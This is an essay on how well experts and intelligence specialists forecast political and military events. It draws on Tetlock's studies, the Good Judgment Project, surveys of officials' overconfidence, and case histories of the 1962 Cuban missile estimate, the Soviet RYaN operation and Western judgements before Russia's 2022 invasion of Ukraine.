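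The experts' style of thinking predicted their accuracy better than their field of study did. Tetlock called those who applied one big idea to everything "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many smaller and sometimes conflicting ideas "foxes". Foxes were better at both calibration and discrimination. When outcomes surprised the experts, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by 19%. Both groups held on to their beliefs for too long, as Jervis had argued people do.

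Averaging forecasts improved accuracy more for hedgehogs than for foxes. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs and about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts. The hedgehogs had different big ideas, so many of their mistakes cancelled out.

Tetlock also tested the excuses that hedgehogs gave for their errors. Many said that an event had nearly happened, or that they had been right to err on the side of safety, but almost nobody accepted a near miss as an excuse from an opponent. When he adjusted the scores to allow for such excuses, the gap between hedgehogs and foxes remained.

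Considering detailed scenarios made foxes less accurate. Tetlock asked participants to break the question of Quebec's secession into scenarios involving elections, a referendum and the state of the economy. The probabilities they gave these scenarios should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58, and the foxes' average was 2.09. The foxes lost their advantage in accuracy over the hedgehogs, even after adjusting their probabilities to add up to 1. Governments often use scenario exercises to make advisers more open-minded, but this result suggests that such exercises can also make unlikely events seem more likely than they are.

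The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers, tested whether forecasters could do better. It won a tournament held from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, mostly about political events between a month and a year away. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast was between 10% and 90%, so participants couldn't earn good scores just by dismissing far-fetched events.

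The Good Judgment Project recruited more than 2,000 people and identified some as "superforecasters" based on their measured accuracy. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that training forecasters improved accuracy by roughly 8–12% and selecting superforecasters improved it by roughly 25–40%. Participants didn't need to be specialists in the country concerned. But the questions covered short periods, so the results are only weak evidence about who can foresee events decades away.

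### Predicting an adversary's decisions

In a crisis, officials usually need to predict what a particular adversary will do next. Green and Armstrong's *Value of Expertise For Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* tested this kind of prediction by comparing 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices about the decisions people made in eight real conflicts. The experts did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. Experts with more experience were no more accurate than those with less.

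Green and Armstrong suspected that people were neglecting how often each kind of decision occurs. They asked some novices to imagine 100 similar situations and say how many would lead to each decision, which produced 89 forecasts. These were no more accurate than 96 forecasts from novices who picked the decision they thought most likely. Perhaps this isn't surprising, since the novices had no records of similar conflicts to count.

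The two researchers conclude that nobody should use expert judgement to predict decisions in conflicts, which is a strong conclusion to draw from eight conflicts. Two or three unusual outcomes could have lowered most people's scores, however many forecasts the researchers collected. The experts also used unaided judgement, and might have done better with a structured method or data on comparable disputes. Still, the finding fits Kahneman and Klein's account of skill, since advisers get little practice at predicting such decisions.

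### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Specialists did much better on one of the two subjects in the long-range study by Tetlock and colleagues, which used a neglected part of the data behind *Expert Political Judgment*. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock had asked some participants about events up to 25 years away, and by 2022 their answers could be scored. The study compared forecasts of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons with forecasts of which would have their borders changed or lose territory to a secession.

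Only thirteen people took part in 1988 and thirty-four in 1997. The 1988 group included four specialists in nuclear weapons or proliferation. The 1997 group included eleven specialists in proliferation and nine in borders and secession, and the same person could be both. In 1997, people counted as specialists on a subject if they rated themselves highly on it, which they were told to do only if they had written articles or other analysis about it. The rest counted as well-educated generalists on that subject.

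Each group judged the prospects of nuclear proliferation in 21 countries in 1988 and 21 in 1997, and the lists largely overlapped. Forecasters estimated the chance that each country would openly declare itself a nuclear power, backed by at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. India and Pakistan did so in 1998, and North Korea tested a weapon in 2006. Across both years, the outcome was positive within 25 years for five of the 42 questions (12%). Tetlock asked about border changes only in 1997. Nine of the 40 possible changes took place (23%), including the secession in Sudan and changes to Russia's borders with Georgia and Ukraine.

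The groups' average Brier scores were:

| Years ahead | Proliferation specialists | Generalists on proliferation | Border specialists | Generalists on borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| All | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Because most of the events did not happen, 0.25 is too easy a benchmark. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated that a forecaster who always gave the true base rate for the period, which nobody could have known beforehand, would have scored 0.07 on proliferation and 0.13 on borders. On proliferation overall, specialists beat this forecaster by a wide margin and generalists by a narrow one. On borders, both groups beat it, but specialists did no better than generalists.

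The proliferation specialists' advantage came almost entirely from better distinguishing the countries that went nuclear from those that did not. The discrimination term of their Brier score, which measures this ability, was 0.046, twice the generalists' 0.023, while both groups had tiny calibration errors. Over 25 years, the specialists gave the countries that went nuclear an average chance of 72%, compared with the generalists' 52%. They gave the countries that did not go nuclear 9%, compared with the generalists' 13%.

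Specialists in nuclear proliferation raised fewer false alarms about it than generalists did. When specialists put the chance of proliferation above 50%, they were wrong 15 times out of 66 (23%), compared with 37 times out of 83 (45%) for generalists. Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to raise more false alarms, since people who study proliferation have a career interest in making it seem likely. Specialists also missed fewer cases. When they put the chance below 50%, proliferation happened anyway 2% of the time, compared with 4% for generalists. Both groups somewhat overestimated the danger of proliferation, though specialists did so less. Both also underestimated how much borders would change.

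The paper's explanation is that specialists did better on proliferation because its technical requirements follow from well-understood science, while political scientists know much less about what makes borders move. This is plausible, but engineering can explain only part of the advantage, because many countries that could have built a bomb never did. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that "many states can build the bomb but powerful forces deter them", and named South Asia and North Korea as the places where those forces were too weak. The forecaster thought India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and North Korea was five to ten years away. To judge this correctly, the forecaster had to assess what the governments wanted as well as what they could build.

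Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions might reproduce much of the specialists' reasoning. The questions are whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is threatened, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions, military strikes or economic help could persuade it to stop. The country most likely to go nuclear is one that has a programme, seriously fears for its survival, and is unlikely to be reassured or persuaded to stop. If these questions do reproduce much of the reasoning, the specialists' advantage lay mainly in knowing which facts mattered and what they were in each country, and much less in combining them in a complicated way.

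Specialists did better even when the comparison left out easy countries such as Sweden and Brazil and included only the three countries that went nuclear, or those three and Iran. Luck is harder to rule out, because the evidence is weaker than the number of cases suggests. The statistical tests compare the two groups on 126 cases, but these are 42 country questions, each asked over three periods, and only three countries ever changed status.

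The researchers describe many other weaknesses. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought the chance was 3% had to choose between 0% and 10%. Of all answers, 65% were zero. The researchers deliberately chose slow-moving subjects on which forecasters had a reasonable chance of success, and they call the period placid. They warn against drawing sweeping conclusions from the study and see it as a reason to do better ones.

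Long-range forecasts also require forecasters to add up risks over time. If an event has probability f in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 10% risk in each five-year period becomes 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, over 25 years. Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years raised their later estimates by less than this formula requires. Proliferation specialists came closest to the formula, although expertise made no significant difference in the main test. An adviser may therefore judge the danger correctly for the next few years but understate it over 25 years.

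The same study shows how a rare disaster could turn a good forecasting record into a bad one. In 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation specialists put it at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25 years, while generalists said 13% and 18%. Nobody had used one by 2022, so the specialists scored 0.01 and the generalists 0.06, where lower is better. If somebody had used one in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73. The specialists may have understood the danger better, or the danger may have been greater than they thought and the world was lucky.

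For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not, where f is the forecast probability and lower scores are better. If a war breaks out, a forecaster who gave it a 5% chance scores 3.0 and one who gave it 1% scores 4.6, while their Brier scores would be almost the same, at 0.90 and 0.98. The logarithmic score therefore gives forecasters a stronger reason not to put the probability of a disaster too close to zero, but it can't show what the true risk was in a period when no disaster happened.

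### What officials think they know

Most people who use specialists' advice are not specialists themselves. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman gathered 63,130 judgements from 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were students at four military colleges and training schools in North America and Europe between 2015 and 2023, and about three quarters were serving military personnel. Each official estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A few were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

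When officials gave a numerical probability of 90%, the statement was true 57% of the time. The average Brier score of such claims follows from the formula for a forecaster who announces f when the real frequency is p:

(f − p)² + p(1 − p) = (0.90 − 0.57)² + 0.57 × 0.43 = 0.109 + 0.245 = 0.354

When the officials felt almost sure about a statement, they were right about 57% of the time, only slightly better than a coin toss. If they had known this and answered 57%, they would have scored 0.245, compared with 0.25 for answering 50%. Even when they claimed complete certainty, by answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

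Their errors were larger when they believed a statement than when they doubted it. Statements they rated at 10% were true 32% of the time, a gap of 22 percentage points, compared with 33 points at the other end of the scale. To check whether the wording of particular questions caused this, Friedman reversed some of them. He asked some officials how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others whether ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram, again as a probability. The two averages should add up to about 100%. Across 280 pairs they added up to 110%, and 244 pairs came to more than 100%.

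Careers in national security had apparently not made the officials better at judging how certain to be. In a separate survey, 775 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answered the same questions as one War College class and were about as overconfident. Participants in the Good Judgment Project did much better, and were right about 85% of the time when they said 95%, compared with 62% for the officials. The two groups answered different questions, so skill may not explain the whole difference.

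A lesson that took about two minutes to read improved the officials' scores. Friedman gave 689 of them, chosen at random, a page showing how overconfident earlier groups had been and explaining that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who had not seen the page. About 91% of the improvement came from greater caution.

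The lesson took little effort to give, and the experiment is convincing evidence of its immediate effect, but officials who had read it still scored worse than 0.25. They answered the survey straight afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have remembered the lesson a month later. A warning about overconfidence can stop an official from saying 90% when 60% would be right, but it can't help her decide which of two rival explanations is true, because it teaches her nothing about the world.

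### Why intelligence reports look better

Professional intelligence reports have a better record. Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts of the Middle East. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and their main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than their probabilities implied, and events they called unlikely happened less often. A policymaker could have improved the forecasts by moving them further from 50%, whereas the forecasts of the officials in Friedman's study needed to move closer to 50%.

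The American evidence, from two earlier studies that Friedman describes, is more mixed. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in National Intelligence Estimates, which are formal assessments written for senior US policymakers. The early judgements were quite overconfident, but they improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner scored 99 forecasts by US intelligence analysts, who were overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated overall.

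The researchers measured different things, so these results conflict less than they appear to. Friedman collected officials' first impressions and required them to answer every question on a list, including ones about places they had never studied. Analysts writing a report have days or weeks to gather evidence, colleagues who will question doubtful claims, and some freedom to leave out what they can't judge. They may also fear being confidently wrong more than being criticized as too cautious, which would push them towards underconfidence.

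A forecaster's score and apparent confidence also depend on how hard the questions are. An analyst might say 80% whenever she thinks an event is likely. If her office gives her easy questions and 95% of these events happen, she will look underconfident and score 0.07. If it gives her hard questions and 55% happen, she will look overconfident and score 0.31. A study that finds underconfidence and another that finds overconfidence on a different set of questions may therefore both be correct.

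Friedman's comparisons make two other explanations unlikely. One is that analysts often write in words, but officials who used terms such as "almost certain" were also overconfident, and 32% of the statements they described that way were false. The other is that reports often concern the future, while most of his questions concerned the present, but officials were even more overconfident in forecasts.

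Speed alone can't explain how well forecasters are calibrated. The proliferation specialists in the 25-year study judged about one country a minute, yet they were well calibrated. Formal review doesn't guarantee good calibration either, since Miller found overconfidence in the early National Intelligence Estimates, which were official products. The specialists knew their subject, but they also had many easy cases, such as Sweden, where they could safely answer zero. Researchers could separate these influences by having the same analysts answer the same questions twice, first in a minute and later in a reviewed report.

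The same correction will not suit every source. Friedman advises officials who think something is likely to treat the chance as closer to 60% than to 90%, and to discount other people's advice in the same way. That seems sensible for a colleague's quick opinion in a meeting, but it would have made the Canadian reports less accurate, because their forecasts were already too cautious.

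## What the archives show about country specialists

Historians can sometimes use archives to work out how someone who knew a country well came to misjudge it. They can do this fairly well for Cuba in 1962 and less well for the Soviet fear of nuclear attack in the early 1980s. For Ukraine in 2022 they depend mostly on published articles and press reports, because the Russian files are still closed.

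### Cuba: the September estimate

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union sharply increased its arms shipments to Cuba, where Fidel Castro's communist government had defeated an American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs a year earlier. On 19 September the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Moscow's aims, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). They concluded that the Soviets mainly wanted to protect Castro from an American attempt to overthrow him. Ballistic missiles in Cuba would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, they wrote, but sending them would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would carry far greater risks than Soviet leaders had so far accepted. They thought even a submarine base was more likely.

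Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed a missile base to his colleagues on 21 May, and the deployment began in July, according to Zelikow (2018), in *'Documentary Evidence' and Llewellyn Thompson's Berlin/Cuba Assessment of Soviet Motives*. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, twenty-five days after the estimate. The CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* calls the estimate one of the greatest blunders of its kind in the history of American intelligence.

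Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA board responsible for the estimate, defended it two years later in an article for his colleagues, *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964). He pointed out that the agencies had more than a thousand reports from observers in Cuba for the six months before the photographs. The CIA's inspector general later found eight that could be linked to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of those should have made analysts stop and think, but none of these had arrived by 19 September. Keeley (2022), in *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, dates the first credible report to 21 September. Analysts also had good reason to discount such reports, because aerial photographs had repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong.

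Without direct evidence, the analysts reasoned from Soviet habits. Soviet leaders had been careful in earlier crises, and the analysts assumed they knew how furious Americans were about a communist government in Cuba. The analysts concluded that Soviet leaders would expect missiles there to provoke an American attack, and so would not send them.

The analysts were right that the United States would react strongly, but wrong about what Khrushchev expected. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, writes that Khrushchev thought the United States would not dare to act once the missiles were operational. Smith finds no sign that anybody tested the assumption that Moscow understood how angry Americans were. The analysts mispredicted what Khrushchev would do, though they may have been right about his motive. Smith follows the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who concluded that Khrushchev was very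 worried about losing Cuba to an invasion and that the missiles' strategic value came second.

Kent explained that the analysts "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". To Smith this is close to mirror imaging, because the analysts essentially modelled a Soviet leader as a Western rational actor. Kent had heard this criticism before and it annoyed him. He wrote that intelligence services hire country specialists in order to see the world as the other side does, and that telling them to do so was like telling pastry cooks about flour. He described one service that had former communists act as a Kremlin staff. They produced impeccable Marxist solutions that Stalin or Khrushchev would never have considered. Their thorough knowledge of the doctrine gave them little idea of how particular leaders would apply it.

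Smith calls the underlying problem the "paradox of expertise", meaning that the people who know best how a country has behaved may find it hardest to recognise a radical change. This danger is real, but it is often sound to expect a country to behave as it has before. If a government keeps to its usual conduct in nineteen crises out of twenty, an analyst who always predicts that it will is right 95% of the time but misses every exception. Kent claimed that hundreds of other estimates had correctly predicted what foreign governments would do.

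### McCone's better guess

John McCone, the CIA's director, was an industrialist by background and not a specialist on the Soviet Union, and he disagreed with his own analysts. *Memorandum prepared by McCone, October 31* records that he had raised the possibility of missiles with President Kennedy in August. He then left for his honeymoon in France and argued with his staff by cable.

The Soviets were building an expensive network of anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on his cables, McCone could explain the expense only if the network was there to hide and protect ballistic missiles. The analysts considered this and replied on 11 September that they still found other explanations more reasonable. After seeing the finished estimate, he objected in a cable, published as the State Department's *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20*, that a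 base in Cuba would give Moscow a strong bargaining position in its other disputes, and that Moscow "might take an unexpected risk" to get it.

McCone was right, but his main argument only weakly supported his conclusion. Anti-aircraft missiles would also help Castro survive an American attack, so the Soviets might well have sent them for that reason alone. He made a better argument in the cable of 10 September, where he noted that the defences seemed to exceed what Moscow gave most of its satellites. This at least suggested that the shipment was unusual. Smith quotes a scholarly study that found "no interesting general lesson" in McCone's dissent.

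That judgement seems too harsh, because McCone urged frequent reconnaissance flights, which would have been sensible even if he had been wrong. An official who put the chance of nuclear missiles at only 10% would still have had good reason to want more photographs, although flying over the new air defences was risky. Kent disliked estimates that listed everything an enemy might do, because he thought policymakers needed a best guess and would stop listening if they heard too many worst cases. According to Smith, American officials have increasingly asked analysts since the 1990s to describe unlikely outcomes that would matter a great deal.

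Distance and secrecy weakened McCone's case further. CIA's *Photo Gap Delayed Discovery* suggests that his cables probably had much less effect than he would have had by pressing the point in person in Washington. A CIA post-mortem released by the National Security Archive says that a ban on publishing reports of possible missiles also prolonged the analysts' scepticism "until the eleventh hour". Without the ban, an item on the missiles might have reached readers in the last days of September. McCone put a question mark in the margin where the post-mortem claimed that there had been no valid reports before the estimate.

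### Thompson and Khrushchev's way out

A month after the estimate, Kennedy had a Soviet specialist in his meetings. Llewellyn Thompson had been ambassador in Moscow until that summer and knew Khrushchev personally. On 18 October, he advised Kennedy to "make it as easy as possible for [Khrushchev] to back down", according to secret recordings of the meetings quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1997).

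On 26 October Khrushchev offered in a private letter to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning he publicly demanded that the Americans also withdraw their missiles from Turkey. Kennedy thought Khrushchev could not return to the earlier offer after making a public one. Thompson told Kennedy that Khrushchev might, because he needed to be able to say he had saved Cuba from an invasion. When Cuban or Soviet gunners fired on American reconnaissance planes that day, some advisers saw a new escalation by Moscow. Thompson warned that nobody could draw any conclusion from the firing, according to the record kept by the JFK Library. He was guarding against an error Jervis later described, that of treating whatever a rival's subordinates do as part of one plan. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 that day without Moscow's approval.

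Kennedy wrote back accepting the terms of the private letter and sent his brother Robert to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* reports that Robert Kennedy offered a promise not to invade Cuba, and that Dobrynin then asked about Turkey. Robert Kennedy had instructions to say that the United States would also remove its missiles there, provided the Soviets kept this secret. The next morning, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba.

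Historians disagree about how much Thompson contributed. Zelikow calls Thompson's judgements during the crisis "astonishingly good" and credits him with persuading Kennedy to insist on the earlier offer. Sheldon Stern, who studied the recordings, argues in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe* that Kennedy never expected the plan to work and went along with it mainly to placate his advisers. Stern says Kennedy ended the crisis through the secret bargain over Turkey, a kind of trade that Thompson had opposed.

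The recordings support Stern's account of Kennedy's state of mind, since Kennedy kept repeating that Khrushchev would "come back on Turkey". But Thompson may have been right about Khrushchev even though he didn't convince Kennedy. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked in Soviet archives, concluded in *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997) that before Khrushchev learned of the private offer, he had already decided to settle for a promise not to invade Cuba. If so, Thompson judged better than Kennedy what Khrushchev would accept. But the private offer reached Moscow before Khrushchev's public reply went out, so nobody can be sure he would have kept to his decision without it.

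Thompson also had an easier question than the September analysts, who had to judge whether Khrushchev would secretly do something he had never done before. Thompson knew Khrushchev and had to judge what he would need in order to retreat once the Americans had caught him. Thompson had photographs, two letters and new Soviet replies every day or so. He had also seen secret Soviet warnings about Berlin that most of the administration had not, so some of his advantage came from access to information.

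The Soviets had told several Western officials that in November they would settle the status of West Berlin, a Western-held enclave inside East Germany. This puzzled Thompson until the Americans found the missiles. He then concluded that Khrushchev wanted them in place for a confrontation over Berlin. Kennedy adopted this theory, and leaving the missiles alone now seemed to him to mean facing a worse crisis within weeks.

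Soviet records have not settled whether Thompson was right. The notes of the meeting on 21 May list the plan under assistance to Cuba, but they also record that "This will be an offensive policy". Zelikow quotes two historians, Don Munton and David Welch, who call the Berlin theory "by far the least plausible" explanation. He replies that the same few leaders ran both plans on the same timetable and reviewed them together at a meeting on 1 July. He argues that anyone who thinks the timing was a coincidence must assume that those leaders did not understand what they were doing. His argument is reasonable, but it infers a motive that no surviving document records. Specialists can therefore still disagree about a government's motives after its archives have shown what it did and when.

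### RYaN: officers who reported what they did not believe

Unlike Kent's analysts, many Soviet intelligence officers in the early 1980s apparently did not write what they thought. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, told his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence then began operation RYaN, named after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", to detect the preparations in time.

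Much of the evidence comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain. He and the historian Christopher Andrew published the KGB's orders in *Instructions from the Centre* (1991). In a directive of February 1983, KGB headquarters told its London office to watch for things like lights burning late in government buildings, unusual numbers of parked cars, and a rise in the price paid to blood donors. Anyone who had lived in London for a while would have known that British donors were not paid.

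According to Gordievsky, his colleagues did not believe that the West was planning a surprise attack, but they reported the signs Moscow had asked for because they didn't want to contradict their superiors. Headquarters found these reports alarming and asked for more. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, wrote in his memoirs that he too considered the exercise a waste of time, but that such orders were not open to discussion.

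Bayes' rule shows how harmless reports could add up to a false alarm. Suppose headquarters starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that an attack is coming. Officials work late for many reasons, so a lit window is about equally likely whether or not they are planning a war. Ten reports of lit windows should therefore leave the odds unchanged. If headquarters wrongly treats each report as independent and twice as likely before an attack, ten reports multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and an attack seems slightly more likely than not. The officers in London could have corrected the mistake by reporting how often they saw lit windows in ordinary weeks and what they thought the lights meant, but Moscow had not asked for their opinion, only for signs of danger.

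In November 1983 NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which its staffs rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Relations between the Soviet Union and the West were already very bad. The Soviets had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to station new missiles in Western Europe. Gordievsky reported that Moscow sent an urgent telegram to its offices abroad, wrongly claiming that American bases had gone on alert. The Soviets also raised the readiness of some air units in East Germany and Poland.

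How close this came to war is still disputed. In May 1984 the US intelligence agencies judged in a special estimate, since declassified, that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews intelligence for the president, found that estimate overconfident and wrote that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". The board's report remained secret until 2015. Simon Miles used Eastern bloc archives to argue in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders did not fear an attack during the exercise and that RYaN was still in its infancy.

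Each side has evidence about a different part of the Soviet government. Gordievsky could see from London what Moscow was asking for, which is weak evidence of what the leaders believed. The alert of air units is also ambiguous, because a careful commander might order one during any large enemy exercise. Miles's findings count against panic among the leaders, though historians still can't read all of the leadership's papers. The board's report deserves some weight because its members could read intelligence that outside historians could not, but they too were inferring fear from military activity.

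The claim that officers reported against their own judgement does not depend on the outcome of this dispute. Its main sources are Gordievsky and Wolf, who both had reasons to present themselves as more sensible than their superiors. The orders that Gordievsky copied are better evidence, and they show that Moscow asked for signs of an attack but set no comparable task of looking for signs that none was coming.

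### Ukraine: the right war and the wrong outcome

American and British intelligence agencies correctly predicted that Russia would attempt a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine* (Renz, 2023) notes that some American officials also reportedly expected Kyiv to fall within days. They judged Russia's intentions correctly, which is usually considered the harder task, but misjudged its military capability.

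Many specialists outside government misjudged the intention too. The political scientist Peter Rutland writes in *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (The National Interest, 2024) that most analysts, himself included, found it too hard to imagine that Vladimir Putin would start such a devastating war, even though American intelligence had documented the build-up. Their mistake resembles the one in the 1962 estimate, but they had much better evidence than Kent's staff did.

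In *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), the military historians Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien make the strongest criticism of the specialists. They write that the expert community grossly overestimated the Russian army and dismissed Ukraine's chances of resisting effectively, both with remarkable certainty. According to The National Interest, they examined 181 publications from 26 think tanks and 19 newspapers and magazines, and held three workshops with some of the experts.

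Cohen and O'Brien found that most of the analysis came from ten to twenty people at Washington think tanks, whom journalists consulted repeatedly. These analysts compared inventories, in which Russia had ten times as many aircraft as Ukraine and four times as many tanks. They also thought of the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when air strikes and fast-moving columns quickly defeated a weaker army. None had done serious research on Ukraine's military, although it had been fighting since 2014. Because these few people used the same comparisons, their agreement was little better evidence than the judgement of any one of them.

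*What Analysts Missed Before Russia's Invasion*, a column in The Cipher Brief, makes a similar complaint. American officials had worked directly with Ukrainian units and had no access to Russian ones, yet nearly all the experts quoted in the media were specialists on the Russian army. More Ukraine specialists would probably have helped, but the column also gives a reason for doubt. American generals spent years training Iraqi and Afghan forces and repeatedly praised them to Congress, but those forces collapsed when they had to fight. Despite having the direct contact that the analysts of Ukraine lacked, the generals overestimated the forces they trained, whereas the analysts had underestimated Ukraine's.

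Renz, who studies the Russian military, had already answered earlier versions of the criticism that Cohen and O'Brien published in 2022. She denies that specialists generally expected a quick Russian victory. In her account, politicians and pundits had neglected Russia's army for years, were shocked when it seized Crimea in 2014, and then exaggerated its strength. Specialists warned against this. Tor Bukkvoll, a Norwegian analyst, wrote in 2016 that overestimating Russia was now the greater danger. Dmitry Gorenburg, an American analyst, had pointed out that an operation that met almost no resistance was little evidence of how well Russian troops would fight.

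Renz also argues that specialists knew the limits of counting tanks but did it anyway, because morale, leadership and corruption are hard to measure and their effects vary from war to war. An army's power also depends on its opponent. A specialist can describe Russia's strengths and weaknesses correctly and still be unable to predict how a particular invasion will go.

The two sides are partly talking about different people. Cohen and O'Brien looked at what think tanks and the press published. Renz counts as experts those who know the region and its language and have a record of research on the Russian military, in most cases from before 2014. Her definition excludes many of the commentators who made the boldest predictions. But the warnings she cites are weaker evidence than they seem, since someone who cautioned in 2016 against exaggerating Russian power could easily have expected Kyiv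 to fall in 2022. Settling how many specialists were wrong would require scoring a list of dated predictions, which neither side did.

Both sides also have a stake in the argument. Renz is defending her own field, and critics of Cohen and O'Brien accuse them of wanting to discredit opponents of full support for Ukraine. They also disagree about how much harm the error did. O'Brien and Cohen say that pessimism about Ukraine's chances limited the weapons it received before the invasion. Renz considers this hard to verify, and Rutland mentions other reasons for withholding weapons, such as the fear that Russia would capture advanced ones. He adds that the pessimists were not wrong about everything. Russia occupied as much as 27% of Ukraine and still held 18% in October 2024.

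Some specialists put much of the blame on Moscow. An analyst of the Russian military who had served on President Obama's National Security Council staff argued in War on the Rocks' *Start with the Political* (2022) that Russia's "inaccurate and chauvinistic assumptions about Ukraine" had helped cause the failure. On this view, specialists may have judged the army roughly correctly but assumed that its leaders would use it sensibly. That explains the error but doesn't excuse it, because anyone forecasting a war has to forecast how the leaders will conduct it. Kent's staff had likewise assumed that the other side would not blunder. Rutland cites a finding by the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow that countries that started wars since 1945 lost 80% of them. A generalist who knew only that figure would have had some reason to doubt a quick Russian success.

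Russia's intelligence services knew Ukraine far better than most Western analysts did, with agents in the country and no language barrier. Yet the Washington Post reported in August 2022 that the FSB, the Russian security service responsible for Ukraine, had assured the Kremlin that Ukrainians would welcome Russian troops and that their government would fall quickly. Polls done for the FSB had suggested that many Ukrainians would resist. The newspaper relied heavily on Ukrainian and Western officials, who had an interest in making the FSB look foolish. If the account is right, the FSB had the relevant facts but its reports did not reflect them. Whether its officers believed those reports or were telling Putin what he wanted to hear will probably remain unclear until the files open. RYaN suggests that the second explanation is quite possible, although Soviet officers in the 1980s exaggerated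 a danger that Moscow feared, while the FSB would have been promising a success that Moscow hoped for.

### Cases chosen because they failed

Historians study these episodes because something went wrong, or nearly did, and this can make specialists look less reliable than they are. Suppose a government asks country specialists 500 questions and they are wrong 10% of the time, and it asks generalists 50 questions and they are wrong 30% of the time. The archives will contain 50 failures by specialists and 15 by generalists. A historian who looks only at failures will find more than three times as many by specialists, even though the specialists were a third as likely to be wrong on each question.

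Few people study estimates that correctly predicted a cautious government would stay cautious, so it is hard to say which habits of thought cause failures. Reliance on precedent clearly contributed to the error in the Cuban estimate. But Kent wrote that the agencies produced 50 to 80 national estimates a year, and many of the correct ones must have relied on precedent too. To learn whether the habit does more harm than good, a researcher would need a sample of estimates chosen before anyone knew how they turned out. Miller's study of proliferation judgements came closer to this by scoring right and wrong estimates together.

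The known successes are a selected sample too. People remember McCone's hunch because it was right, and nobody has a comparable list of intelligence directors' hunches that proved wrong. Thompson's reputation owes much to the fact that Khrushchev gave way. The historical comparisons in Cohen and O'Brien's appendix, which include the Russo-Japanese War and the Iraqi army in 1990, are also selected. Cohen and O'Brien chose wars whose likely outcome most observers had misread, so the comparisons can't show whether such misreadings are common.

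Better methods would prevent some of these errors, but probably not all. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable, partly because the cure for one kind of failure tends to cause another. Renz quotes his warning that the belief that perfecting analytic procedures can prevent disasters is "illusory", and dangerous if it makes governments overconfident. An agency that has missed an attack can respond by requiring less evidence before it gives a warning. It will then give more false alarms, and its readers will start to ignore its warnings or, worse, act on a false one.

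The trade-off is severe when attacks are rare. A rival might prepare an attack in one year out of a hundred. A warning system that catches 90% of real preparations and gives a false alarm in 10% of peaceful years would then average 0.9 correct alarms and 9.9 false ones per century, so only one alarm in twelve would be real. Demanding stronger evidence would reduce the false alarms but increase the chance of missing the attack. RYaN, run by a country whose leaders remembered the German surprise attack of 1941, erred towards false alarms, while the September estimate erred towards missing a real threat.

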